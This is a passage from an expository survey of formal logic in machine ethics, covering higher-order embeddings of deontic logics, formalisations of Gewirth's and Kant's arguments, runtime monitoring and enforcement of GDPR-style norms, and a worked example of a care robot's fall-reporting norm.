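Since $x$ may have any type, this line covers quantification over residents, properties and maxims. It assumes that the same individuals exist in all worlds, but a designer who wants the set of residents to vary between worlds can replace it. The whole encoding of E, including the quantifiers, takes about 30 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

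Next, the designer proves that the embedding is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in all Henkin models. For E, the proof matches each ranking of worlds with a Henkin model that makes the same formulas true. The theorem covers only propositional E, not the version with quantifiers. The code can still contain mistakes despite a proof on paper, so Benzmüller and colleagues also recommend testing each embedding on problems with known answers.

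The designer adds norms and facts and starts asking questions only after that. The Sledgehammer command sends a conjecture to several provers, while the model finder Nitpick looks for a counterexample. If an answer looks wrong, the designer can revise the norms or switch to another logic, as Benzmüller and colleagues did when the data-protection example failed in standard deontic logic.

### Does a decidable problem stay decidable?

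Higher-order logic is undecidable, which makes it an odd home for a decidable modal logic. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that their translation turns decidable modal problems into decidable higher-order ones. Their example is $\Box(\varphi \land \psi)$. The claim that this formula is true at every world becomes

$$\forall w\,\forall v\,\big(\neg R(w,v) \lor (\varphi(v) \land \psi(v))\big)$$

which belongs to the decidable guarded fragment, with $R(w,v)$ as the guard.

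The example covers only "necessarily". In the term for conditional obligation, the inner quantifier gives $\forall y\,(\varphi(y) \to R(w,y))$, which has no guard because $\varphi(y)$ does not contain $w$. But the translation of E needs only two variables, so it belongs to the two-variable fragment, which is also decidable. The claim is therefore true of propositional E as well. The condition that the ranking is transitive needs a third variable and has no guard, so neither the guarded fragment nor the two-variable fragment covers that case.

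In a sense the claim is true of every faithful embedding, because a program could always translate a formula back into the original logic and decide it there. But the embedding may lose the decision procedure, since a general prover that receives a formula without a proof may search forever. Benzmüller and colleagues answer that Isabelle/HOL and Leo-III, a prover for higher-order logic, pass such problems on to specialised solvers. This often works well in practice, but it does not guarantee an answer.

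For propositional E, a designer can restore the guarantee of an answer by searching for proofs and finite countermodels in parallel. This doesn't work for every formula when the norms quantify over people or properties.

### Gewirth's argument for rights

The most ambitious LogiKEy case study concerns the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that every agent must accept a basic moral principle just by virtue of acting. The argument runs roughly as follows:

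1. I act for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. I therefore have a right to them.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

Gewirth called the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, formalised the argument in José Carmo and Andrew Jones's logic of conditional obligation. They added quantifiers to the logic, and also a way to evaluate sentences from a speaker's perspective, because the argument starts from "I".

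One of their axioms states that whatever an agent needs for a good purpose is itself good for that agent:

$$\forall P\,\forall M\,\forall a\,\big((\mathit{Good}(a,P) \land \mathit{Needs}(a,M,P)) \to \mathit{Good}(a,M(a))\big)$$

Here $P$ ranges over purposes, $M$ over properties and $a$ over individuals. An agent has a right to a property if nobody ought to interfere with the agent having it.

Isabelle/HOL verified the full argument. People chose the logic, wrote the axioms and laid out the intermediate steps, which follow Gewirth's text closely. Automated provers could fill every gap between those steps. Checking the finished proof takes less than a second on a laptop, not counting the work of finding it.

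Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also found premises that Gewirth had left out. They replaced "ought implies can", which was too weak, with "what ought to be so ought to be possible". They also had to add the premise that if an agent necessarily regards something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case. A sceptic who rejects the conclusion can now dispute this premise, because it takes the argument from what an agent values to what ought to be, which is much of what Gewirth set out to prove.

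Another added premise is that somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if it cannot come about. This implies that if an incurable illness makes Ada's well-being impossible, somebody is interfering with her well-being. The proof relies on this equivalence to replace "Ada can have freedom and well-being" with "nobody interferes with Ada's freedom and well-being" inside an obligation.

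Nitpick found a model of the axioms with one individual and two worlds, so they are consistent. This model does not show that they remain consistent when there are two individuals whose claims might conflict.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller mention András Kornai's proposal to use Gewirth's principle to constrain artificial general intelligence. In its present form, the principle would not help the care robot much, because it treats freedom and well-being as a single property. The robot has to choose between them when Ada is hurt and wants to be left alone.

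### Kant with a variable for maxims

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, states the Formula of Universal Law as a single axiom, also on top of Carmo and Jones's logic. A maxim is a triple $(C, A, G)$: in circumstances $C$, do act $A$ for goal $G$. An agent wills a maxim if the agent does the act whenever the circumstances hold. A maxim is effective if its goal comes about exactly when the agent wills it. The axiom is

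$$\forall M\,\forall s\,\big(\mathit{WellFormed}(M,s) \to (\mathit{NotUniversalizable}(M,s) \to \mathit{Prohibited}(M,s))\big)$$

A maxim is not universalizable if it would be ineffective when everyone willed it. Unlike Olson's rule, this principle is a sentence of the logic, with a variable that ranges over all maxims. Adding it takes about 100 lines of code. Nitpick confirmed that the axiom is consistent with the underlying logic but doesn't follow from it.

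Singh then proved that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. The proofs assume that if everyone lies about something, nobody believes it any more, and that a lie, unlike a joke, needs someone to believe it. Singh also proved that it is permissible to lie to a murderer who asks where the victim is. This third proof follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who argues that such a murderer is hiding a purpose, so the lie is told to someone who is already lying. People supplied these definitions and assumptions, and Isabelle's automated methods completed the short proofs.

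The definition of a well-formed maxim undermines these results. Singh wants to exclude empty maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", and requires

$$\forall w\,\big(\neg(C \to G) \land \neg(C \to A(s))\big)$$

with every part evaluated at $w$. With the ordinary "if ... then", $\neg(C \to G)$ is true only where $C$ is true and $G$ is false. The circumstances of a well-formed maxim therefore hold in every world, while its act and its goal occur in none. It follows that $s$ does not will the maxim, so "if everyone willed it, it would be ineffective" is trivially true, and the axiom prohibits it. This applies to jokes as much as to lies. If the code matches the printed definition, the proof that joking is permissible can succeed only because its assumptions contradict one another.

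Singh's explanation would fit a weaker condition, which requires only that the circumstances hold in some world without the goal and in some world without the act. The proofs would then have to be redone. Using Nitpick to search for a model of the assumptions about joking could have exposed the mistake, since showing that the axiom is consistent does not show that the assumptions of each later proof are consistent.

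Singh also used eight tests to compare the system with the bare logic and with an older formalization by Moshe Kroy. Singh's system passed all eight, Kroy's passed two, and the bare logic passed none. Some tests check whether a system can prohibit acts it should prohibit, but none checks whether it can permit anything.

Even with a corrected definition, the verdict would depend on how somebody words the maxim. Singh describes a man who lies for money "when my name is John Doe". If only people with that name lie, people still trust each other, and the maxim passes. Olson's procedure likewise takes the maxim as given. Singh says the system is not yet ready for deployment, partly because nobody has a reliable way to turn a real situation into the right maxim.

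### Would a propositional Gewirth be trivial?

Benzmüller and colleagues doubt that anyone could put Gewirth's argument into propositional logic without making it vacuous. They offer no propositional version, but a designer could write one by using a letter for each step and adding a rule from each letter to the next. The program would derive the last letter from the first whatever the letters stood for, so it would also derive "I may do as I please" if someone gave the last letter that meaning. The designer would have assumed the rules, and all the reasoning would be in them. In the higher-order version, the step from a purpose to freedom and well-being follows from axioms about all purposes and properties.

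Grounding the axioms gives a better propositional version. Nitpick's model, with one individual, one perspective and two worlds, has only four purposes and four properties, so a program can write out every instance. The result has real content, but it doesn't prove the principle for larger groups, and the number of instances grows exponentially. With ten individuals, ten perspectives and two worlds, there are $2^{20}$ purposes, about a million, and $2^{200}$ properties.

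So the doubt is justified if the aim is to prove the principle, but a robot doesn't necessarily need higher-order logic to obey it. Once people accept the conclusion, a designer can write "do not interfere with Ada's freedom or well-being" as an ordinary rule, although someone still has to define what counts as interference.

### When expressive power saves work

A more expressive logic usually makes reasoning harder, but it can also shorten a proof dramatically. The philosopher George Boolos gave an extreme example in 1987. It has five premises:

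$$
\begin{aligned}
&f(n,1) = 2\\
&f(1,x+1) = f(1,x) + 2\\
&f(n+1,x+1) = f(n, f(n+1,x))\\
&D(1)\\
&D(x) \to D(x+1)
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose $D(x)$ means "the duty to report is still in force in minute $x$". The duty is in force in the first minute, and if it is in force in one minute, it is in force in the next. The conclusion is $D(f(5,5))$: the duty is in force in minute $f(5,5)$.

The obvious proof applies the last premise once for each minute. But $f$ grows so fast that $f(4,4)$ is a tower of powers, $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$, with 65,536 twos, and $f(5,5)$ is far larger. Boolos showed that a first-order proof without intermediate lemmas needs on the order of $f(5,5)$ steps, too many to write down in this universe. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* adds that lemmas would not make the first-order proof feasible, because the lemma it needs quantifies over properties, which first-order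 logic cannot do.

In higher-order logic a designer can define

$$N(x) = \forall P\,\Big(\big(P(1) \land \forall y\,(P(y) \to P(y+1))\big) \to P(x)\Big)$$

This means that $x$ has every property that holds of 1 and, whenever it holds of a number, also holds of the next. $D$ is such a property, so it is enough to prove $N(f(5,5))$, which takes only a few general lemmas about $f$. Once someone supplies one definition of this kind by hand, current provers find the lemmas and finish in milliseconds, but they generally don't find the definition themselves.

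A first-order prover could imitate the short proof if the designer added axioms about sets, but it would then use more than Boolos's five premises. The example is also artificial. It shows that a more expressive logic can save an enormous amount of work, but none of the case studies in machine ethics reports a norm for which it does.

### How strong the tools are

Higher-order provers have become much better. Nineteen systems took part in the 2025 world championship for automated provers (Sutcliffe, 2026, *The CADE-30 Automated Theorem Proving System Competition*), which included 500 higher-order problems. According to results from TPTP, the problem library used in such competitions, Vampire 5.0 solved 449 of them in 6.4 seconds on average, E (a prover unrelated to Åqvist's logic) solved 395, and Leo-III solved 242. An older version of Vampire solved 455 but is listed with no proofs, while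 Vampire 5.0 produced 439. A machine that has to justify its decisions needs the proofs as well. Vampire was the first prover to win all eight divisions of the championship (TU Wien Informatics, 2025, *VAMPIRE Proves Itself*), and it won every division again in July 2026 (TU Wien Informatics, 2026, *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI*).

Many higher-order problems in that library come from formalised mathematics. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller, 2026) provides a closer test for moral reasoning, with a benchmark built from Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. The benchmark's 294 theorems use the same kind of embedding as the ethical case studies, with quantifiers over properties inside modal operators. Six provers together proved 227 of them within ten seconds and only five more within a minute, so a robot with a five-minute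 deadline can't expect to prove many more by waiting.

The settings mattered far more. The prover Zipperposition solved 101 theorems in a single mode and 213 with the combination of modes its developers recommend. Vampire did not come first in any configuration.

Language models can now help write the formulas. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (January 2026), Farjami, Redondi and Valentino varied the logic while keeping the rest of the system the same. A language model translated a premise, a conclusion and an explanation into formulas, and Isabelle/HOL tried to prove the conclusion. If the proof failed, the model revised the explanation, up to three times. Of the 103 test cases, 47 involved reasoning typical of medical ethics, for example about whether to treat a feverish, confused patient who refuses life-saving treatment.

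Standard deontic logic with GPT-4o did best, producing a provable explanation in 77.67% of cases. First-order logic did worse overall but better on everyday reasoning. The two richer deontic logics, E and Carmo and Jones's, were harder to write correctly and led to more syntax errors. Proving was not the main difficulty, since Carmo and Jones's logic had the shortest average solving time, although that average includes only successful runs. Newer models than the two in the study, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, may well make fewer syntax errors.

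A provable explanation can still be a bad one. When a proof fails, the model can add whatever premise was missing, and the system checks only whether the premises are consistent, not whether they are true. A model could therefore justify leaving the patient untreated by adding the premise that a refusal is always decisive.

### Workbench or component

Benzmüller and colleagues want to use these tools inside machines as well as in designing them. In their proposed architecture, an AI planner suggests an action, and a separate ethical reasoner checks it against formal norms before the machine carries it out. They cite the data-protection example as evidence that a machine can reason about violations while it is running. But that example involves only two people and two data records, and one search still timed out. They leave deployment in cars, homes and robots to future research.

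The evidence so far supports a more modest use of higher-order logic tools, which is to help designers. In each case study, people chose the logic, added missing premises and decided what to do when a tool returned nothing. Benzmüller and colleagues respond to worries about undecidability by saying that only some ways of writing a theory in higher-order logic suit the tools, and that each embedding needs a proof of faithfulness. This advice is sound for a designer but not enough for a robot with a deadline, because faithfulness ensures that an answer is correct but doesn't limit how long it takes to compute.

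The workbench also depends on the proof assistant's automation. When Benzmüller translated thirty theories about Gödel's argument into another proof assistant, Lean 4, all the statements carried over. But Lean's core has no model finder and nothing like Sledgehammer, so the new version could be used to re-prove known results but was poorly suited to exploring open questions.

The approach has a good record of finding mistakes. The prover Leo-II found a previously unnoticed inconsistency in the axioms of Gödel's 1970 manuscript. A care home could search its own norms for contradictions in the same way, and if it does this before the robot starts work, it makes little difference whether the search takes a minute or a night.

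## Rich specifications and fast run-time checks

A care home can run a prover all night to check its norms for contradictions. But after a fall, the home's robot has five minutes to tell a nurse and perhaps a few seconds to decide what to do first. Levesque and Brachman wanted to meet such deadlines by restricting the language. They call this a "pseudo-solution", like faster provers and time limits, because a real solution provably cannot exist. They prefer restricting the language because people can still work out exactly what the system's answers mean.

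### Who does the work that the language leaves out

Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, reply that restricting a language shifts the hard work to the user. Much of their evidence comes from NIKL, a system in which users define concepts and a program files each one under the more general concepts that cover it. NIKL had no "or" for building definitions, so a user could not define a legally employable person in the United States as someone of employable age who is a citizen or a legal immigrant. It also had no "not", so a user could not define "essential hypertension" as high blood pressure with none of the known causes.

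When researchers rewrote ABEL, a program that diagnoses acid-base disorders, in NIKL, the system could classify fewer than a third of its concepts. Users had to enter the rest as bare names, without the definitions NIKL needed to classify them. NIKL's limits explain only part of this, since some medical concepts have no exact definition in any language.

Different users also invented different workarounds. ABEL and XPLAIN (a program that explained treatment with the heart drug digitalis) had originally relied on the same notion of cause and could share a text generator. NIKL could not express everything the two programs needed, so the people who rewrote them in NIKL devised separate workarounds, which made the programs incompatible. A robot maker could have the same problem if programmers in different homes define a letter for "a fall that calls for a report" differently.

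How much work moves to the user depends on the restriction. Doyle and Patil also give a recursive definition that NIKL could not express: a person is at risk of infection if they are in contact with someone who is infected or at risk. Datalog can express it in two short rules. Their evidence therefore counts more against NIKL and its relatives than against Horn rules, although Horn rules cannot express some things either, such as "tell Ana or Ben".

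Their other main objection is about time. Levesque and Brachman picture the reasoner as a subroutine that the robot calls and then has to wait for. Doyle and Patil answer that people drop a tool halfway through a job if it isn't working, and that even computers have an abort key. They would run the reasoner as a separate process that the robot can interrupt. They add that any guaranteed speed is too slow for some task, and that one late answer would be a catastrophe in only a few critical applications, which they say need their own design criteria.

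They would also rather limit a troublesome construct than ban it. People understand sentences with clauses nested three or four deep but not much deeper, so a grammar of spoken language can limit nesting to that depth. Similarly, a language for norms could allow a few short "or" statements. Three such statements with two options each give a program only eight cases to check.

The care robot is one of the critical applications that Doyle and Patil set aside. An abort key lets the robot interrupt its reasoner and move, but the robot still doesn't know whether it may open Ada's door. Levesque and Brachman therefore have the better argument about the moment of action, while Doyle and Patil have the better argument about writing the norms down, because somebody has to work out by hand, and remember to update, whatever the language cannot express.

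The two positions conflict only if one language has to serve both purposes. Levesque and Brachman themselves describe KRYPTON, which combined a full first-order prover with a fast reasoner for definitions. They also concede that a system that acquires its knowledge piecemeal may need full first-order logic.

### What a machine can work out in seconds

Stenseke's survey of the complexity of ethics suggests that some such division is unavoidable whatever logic the designer picks. It concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, because most problems that moral theories pose are intractable or undecidable, especially if the machine has to find the best answer. A machine therefore has to settle for answers that are good enough given its time, memory, knowledge and earlier learning.

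Under one version of the Golden Rule, for example, an agent checks each of $n$ possible actions against its own $p$ preferences to find out whether it would accept being treated that way. This takes about $np$ checks, or 1,000 for 20 actions and 50 preferences. But a judge who follows this version can never send anyone to prison, since the judge would not want to go there. If the agent instead uses the preferences of the $o$ people affected, it needs about $npo$ checks. For 40 people, that is 40,000 checks, which a computer finishes almost at once, but somebody must first find out each person's 50 preferences and how each action would affect them.

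Other problems are intractable even with that knowledge. If a robot plans by predicting what others will do, and they are also predicting the robot, it has to solve planning problems inside planning problems. With four models of other agents at each of four levels, Stenseke counts 256 such problems, each of them PSPACE-complete for a finite planning period. People apparently manage by reasoning through fewer levels, about 1.5 on average in the experiments that Stenseke cites.

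Storing rules is the obvious way to save time. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, measured the saving in a simulation with ten situations. Each possible action had a value between $-40$ and $+40$, which the programs did not know at first. One program tried every action, then compared all the results each time the situation came up again. Another also tried every action, but then stored the best one as a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y". Both ended up choosing the best actions, but the program with stored rules used a twentieth as many computing steps as the first.

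The stored rules are fast because the program did the slow work earlier. In the simulation, it tried everything once, including the actions worth $-40$, but a home can't let a robot experiment to find out what happens when nobody reports a fall. The program also never reconsiders a stored rule, so it would keep following the rule even if the consequences changed. Stenseke calls the trust that old rules are still good "optimistic conservatism". A designer who wants the speed without the experiments has to do the early work in some other way, and the table lists the main options.

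| | Input | Procedure | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | a model of the robot and its surroundings, and a formula | explore every state the model can reach | "yes", or a run that breaks the norm | whatever the model leaves out |
| Monitoring | a growing log and a formula | update a summary after each event | the moments at which the robot broke the norm | whatever nobody logs |
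| Translation to a solver | a written policy and a statement to check | a language model writes formulas and a solver tests them | "valid", "invalid" or "undetermined" | whatever the translation distorts or the format cannot express |

### Checking a model before the robot starts

Checking a formula in one model usually takes far less work than checking it in all models. For basic modal logic, checking a formula in one model takes only linear time, according to Stenseke.

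Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues used this approach in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016). Their agent has a ranked list of ethical principles. It receives several candidate plans, each labelled with the principles it would violate, and picks a plan whose violations are least serious. A model checker runs through the agent's possible decisions and verifies that the agent never picks a plan when a more ethical one is available.

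The guarantee covers the agent's choice of plan, but not whether the labels are correct. Dennis and colleagues state that the agent chooses the most ethical plan as far as it can tell from its beliefs. A care robot that wrongly believes Ada is in bed can therefore satisfy this property while she is lying on the floor.

In *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas check what a self-driving car ought to do, which may differ from what it will do. They use Horty's deontic STIT logic, which ranks outcomes. Their model is a finite graph of the car's states with a number attached to each step, and the numbers determine how good each possible future is. Deciding whether a STIT formula is satisfiable is hard in some STIT logics and impossible in others, but here the model is given, so an algorithm only has to evaluate the formula in it. They also formalise part of Responsibility-Sensitive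 Safety, an industry proposal for how self-driving cars should behave, and find that some of its logical consequences are undesirable.

Suppose the care home's engineers model one resident, one nurse, a five-minute clock and a radio that always works. The model checker confirms that the robot always reports in time. In the actual building, the radio fails in the laundry room, so the proof does not apply there. If the engineers let the radio in the model fail, the checker produces a run in which the message gets lost, and they can add a second channel. But the checker cannot find kinds of failure that the model leaves out.

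Engineers must also leave out more details to keep the model small enough to check. With five yes-or-no facts about each of eight residents, a model already has up to $2^{40}$ states. Model checkers can avoid many of these, but an engineer may still model only one resident and wrongly assume that more residents bring no new problems. For example, two residents may fall at once when the robot can reach only one.

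### Checking the record as it grows

A monitor reads a record of what happens, so it doesn't need a model of the home. Researchers in this area mostly write norms in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which combines quantifiers with operators such as "within 30 days". No procedure can decide entailment in such a logic, but a log contains only finitely many names and events at any moment, so the monitor works on a finite amount of data.

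Basin et al. (2008) presented a monitoring algorithm that allows specifications to use "not", "for every" and "there is" without restriction, even over infinite domains. Temporal operators can be nested freely, as long as those about the future have a time limit. Under one further restriction, the monitor's memory use grows only polynomially with the data in the log so far.

An efficient monitor keeps a short summary of the past and discards the rest of the log. According to *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime*, this fails for several privacy requirements in HIPAA and GLBA, American laws on health records and financial data. The paper proposes keeping summaries for the parts of a policy that allow them and searching the stored log for the other parts.

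The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has become the standard test. Arfelt, Basin and Debois, in *Monitoring the GDPR*, wrote parts of it in MFOTL and checked logs with a tool called MonPoly. Let $\mathit{use}(c,d,u)$ mean that a company uses item $d$ of user $u$'s data, which belongs to category $c$, such as telephone numbers. Two of their rules, lightly adapted, are

$$
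\begin{aligned}
\text{Article 6(1):}\;& \mathit{use}(c,d,u) \to \mathrm{Once}\,\big(\mathit{consent}(u,c) \lor \mathit{ground}(u,c)\big)\\
\text{Article 7(3):}\;& \mathit{use}(c,d,u) \to \big(\mathrm{Once}\,\mathit{ground}(u,c) \lor (\neg\mathit{revoke}(u,c)\ \mathrm{Since}\ \mathit{consent}(u,c))\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The rule for Article 6(1) requires that the user has consented at some point or that the company has claimed another legal ground. By itself, this rule would let the company keep using the data after the user withdrew consent, because the old consent is still in the log. The rule for Article 7(3) prevents this by requiring that no withdrawal has followed the consent.

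Arfelt and colleagues formalised parts of eight of the regulation's 99 articles and found real violations in a log from industry. This coverage is better than the count suggests, because many of the other articles have little to do with what a company's software does from day to day. They set up supervisory authorities, fix penalties or require the company to appoint a data protection officer.

The main limit is that the monitor can't check articles that require interpretation. Personal data must be accurate and up to date, for instance, and no log entry can establish that a recorded address is correct. Even for the articles it does cover, the monitor can check that the company claimed a legal ground and sent a notice, but not whether the claim would hold up in court or whether the notice contained what the law requires. Arfelt and colleagues therefore want human auditors to inspect samples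 of the contents while the machine verifies that every required message went out. In the care home, a monitor can confirm that the robot sent a message about Ada at 02:13, but somebody else has to check that the message wasn't blank.

### From reporting violations to preventing them

If a monitor reports at 02:15 that nobody has told a nurse, the report comes too late for Ada. WhyEnf, a tool that Hublet, Lima and colleagues present in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, intervenes in the system it watches. The designer specifies which events WhyEnf can cause, suppress or only observe. In the paper's data-protection example, it can suppress the use of data and cause its deletion, but it can only observe whether a user consents. WhyEnf blocks the company from using data without consent or another legal ground. If a user asks for deletion and the company does nothing, WhyEnf can order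 the deletion before the 30-day deadline.

A designer can tell from the form of a norm whether WhyEnf can enforce it. To bring about "$A$ and $B$", the tool must be able to bring about both, but to prevent "$A$ and $B$", it only needs to be able to prevent one of them. A duty to make something happen needs a time limit. Hublet and colleagues turned such conditions into rules that a program applies to the formula, and proved that every formula the rules accept is enforceable.

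The tool also has to be fast enough. If $t$ is the time between two ticks of the clock, it must satisfy

$$t > \delta_S + 2\delta_{SE} + \delta_E$$

Here $\delta_S$ is the longest the watched system takes to report events and carry out commands, $\delta_{SE}$ is the longest a message takes to travel between the system and the enforcer, and $\delta_E$ is the longest the enforcer takes to respond. With delays of 50, 200 and 100 milliseconds, the total is 550 milliseconds, so one-second ticks are long enough. If messages can take 450 milliseconds, the total rises to 1,050 milliseconds and the guarantee no longer holds.

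All these are worst-case delays, the measure that Levesque and Brachman insisted on and Doyle and Patil thought too strict. The worst case matters here because a single late command can cause a violation, while a slow average would only be annoying. Hublet and colleagues report that WhyEnf ran in real time with modest overhead and enforced every policy from the earlier GDPR study that a monitor can check.

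Work on data protection also suggests how far software can enforce the law by itself. Kalinowski et al. (2025) worked with a legal expert to derive 16 technically enforceable requirements from the GDPR and used them to test three web application frameworks.

### From a written policy to a solver

Model checking and monitoring both require somebody to write the formulas. In August 2025 Amazon released Automated Reasoning checks, a service in which a language model does most of this writing. A company uploads a policy, such as its rules on parental leave, and the model extracts variables and if-then rules, which an employee can correct and test. When a chatbot later answers a customer, a language model translates the answer into the same variables and a solver checks it against the rules.

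The service may report that the answer is valid, that it contradicts the policy, or that it is true only under further assumptions. If several translations of the same answer disagree, the service reports the ambiguity instead.

The logic is close to propositional. A variable can be true or false, a number, or one option from a fixed list. Part of the care robot's norm might become

```
if fallen and not (unhurt and privacy_asked)
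   and minutes_since_learned > 5 and not nurse_told
then doctor_due
```

The exception is easy to express, and the deadline becomes a comparison between numbers. The encoding has no quantifiers, so the single variable `nurse_told` replaces "some nurse". It also has no operators for obligation, belief or time, so `doctor_due` is an ordinary variable, and something outside the solver has to count the minutes.

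Amazon advertises a verification accuracy of up to 99%. Even at that rate, a robot that makes 300 checks a night would get about three wrong. The errors are also hard to notice because the solver's reasoning is correct. Suppose Ada has slid off her chair, says she is fine and asks the robot to leave her alone. If the language model translates "says she is fine" as `unhurt`, the solver correctly derives that no report is due. That result depends on whether a resident's word is enough to count her as unhurt, but the solver doesn't check this because the translation already treats it as enough.

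A richer logic doesn't remove this weakness. It led to more syntax errors in experiments by Farjami and colleagues. A prover rejects a formula with a syntax error, so the home finds out about the mistake, but the prover accepts a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning.

Translating rules into formulas is safest when people have time to check the result. A care home could have a language model draft formulas from its handbook, then have staff test them on cases whose answers they know, such as a resident who says she is fine but is bleeding. If the translation happens at 02:10, nobody is there to check the formula before the robot acts on it.

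### When AI systems find the proofs

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A proof assistant can check each step of a proof without relying on the person or system that found it. For machine ethics, this mainly reduces the work of proving things at design time. An AI system may now be able to supply intermediate steps like those people had to write out for Gewirth's argument.

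The home could use this to prove that its monitor is correct, meaning that for every possible log, the monitor reports a violation exactly when the log violates the original norm. One proof would cover infinitely many logs, for homes of every size, which no set of tests could do. A manufacturer might once have needed a specialist to spend months writing the proof. After a proof assistant accepts it, the robot runs only the monitor and never has to reason in the rich logic.

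Better provers do not remove undecidability, because no prover can solve the halting problem. A better prover finds the prohibition on opening Ada's door sooner if there is one, but if there is none, the search may still run forever. A failed search becomes more informative, however. If a prover finds nearly all the proofs that exist within a minute, a minute without a proof is good evidence that nothing forbids the act. The home would still have to choose what the robot does in cases where that evidence is wrong.

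A checked proof also doesn't establish that the formula means what the home intended. Singh's proofs about lying and joking passed Isabelle's checks, even though the printed definition of a maxim makes every well-formed maxim impermissible. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in definitions and translations, which people have to read.

### The care robot's norm as a monitor

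Give each fall a number $i$, and let $x$ be the resident and $y$ a nurse. With time in seconds, the first sentence of the norm becomes

$$\forall i\,\forall x\,\Big(\big(\mathit{learn}(i,x) \land \neg\mathit{exempt}(i,x)\big) \to F_{[0,300]}\,\exists y\,\big(\mathit{tell}(y,i) \land \mathit{onDuty}(y)\big)\Big)$$

The condition $\mathit{exempt}(i,x)$ holds if the resident has asked for privacy and not withdrawn the request, and the robot has recorded that the resident is unhurt. The condition $\mathit{onDuty}(y)$ holds if nurse $y$ has clocked in and not yet clocked out. The formula applies at every moment, and a monitor can check it without rewriting it.

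An enforcer cannot guarantee this norm, because it would have to bring about both parts of "the robot tells $y$, and $y$ is on duty", and it can send a message but cannot put a nurse on duty. Hublet and colleagues' rules correctly reject the formula, since no message could satisfy the norm if every nurse had gone home. The designer can solve this by replacing the whole part about $y$ with one event, $\mathit{page}(i)$, which means that the nurses' duty phone has confirmed receiving a message about fall $i$. The enforcer can send such a message as long as the network works, and the home becomes responsible for making sure that somebody carries the phone.

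A simple program for the whole norm might look like this:

```
on learn(i, x) at time t:
    unless unhurt(i) and privacy(x):
        open report(i)
on page(i):
    close report(i)
if report(i) is still open at t + 290:
    send a message about fall i to the duty phone
if report(i) is still open after t + 300:
    record a violation for fall i
    open doctor(i), due by t + 600
on call_doctor(i):
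    close doctor(i)
```

Suppose the robot learns at 02:10:00 that Ada has fallen, which the program records as fall 17, and then gets stuck behind a door. At 02:14:50 the program sends the message itself. If the phone confirms it within ten seconds, the robot has complied. If the network is down, the program records a violation at 02:15 and the robot has until 02:20 to call a doctor, preferably on another line. A message about fall 17 does not count for fall 18, even if Ada fell both times. The program opens one record per fall and does a few comparisons for each open record, so even forty falls at once would not slow it down noticeably.

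The rules resemble the ones Fornara and colleagues translate their norms into. They point out that a duty without a deadline can never be violated, so the doctor's call has a deadline here, although the original norm has none. They also leave advance checks for conflicts between norms to other tools. With rules of this kind, a conflict between reporting a fall and not disturbing the medication round is detected only when it happens.

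| Part of the norm | What the monitor uses | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| "learns that" | an entry in the log | beliefs that the robot should have formed but didn't |
| "a resident" | a name in the entry | falls that the robot can't attribute to one person |
| "must" | an open record | the reasons for the duty, and how it fares against other norms |
| "tell some nurse on duty" | a confirmation from the duty phone | which nurse heard, and whether anyone did |
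| "within five minutes" | a timer | nothing, apart from clock errors |
| "unless the resident is unhurt and has asked for privacy" | two recorded facts | the judgement that she is unhurt |
| "if it told no nurse in time" | a recorded violation | whether the robot could have prevented it |

The entry for "a resident" is the most dangerous. When the robot hears a thud in the room that Ada and Bert share, it knows that one of them has fallen, but $\mathit{learn}(i,x)$ needs a single name. If the software waits for a name before opening a record, the five minutes never start. The designer can let $x$ stand for a room as well as a resident. But a room cannot ask for privacy, so the exception then never applies, and the robot sends its message even if both residents would have preferred that it didn't.
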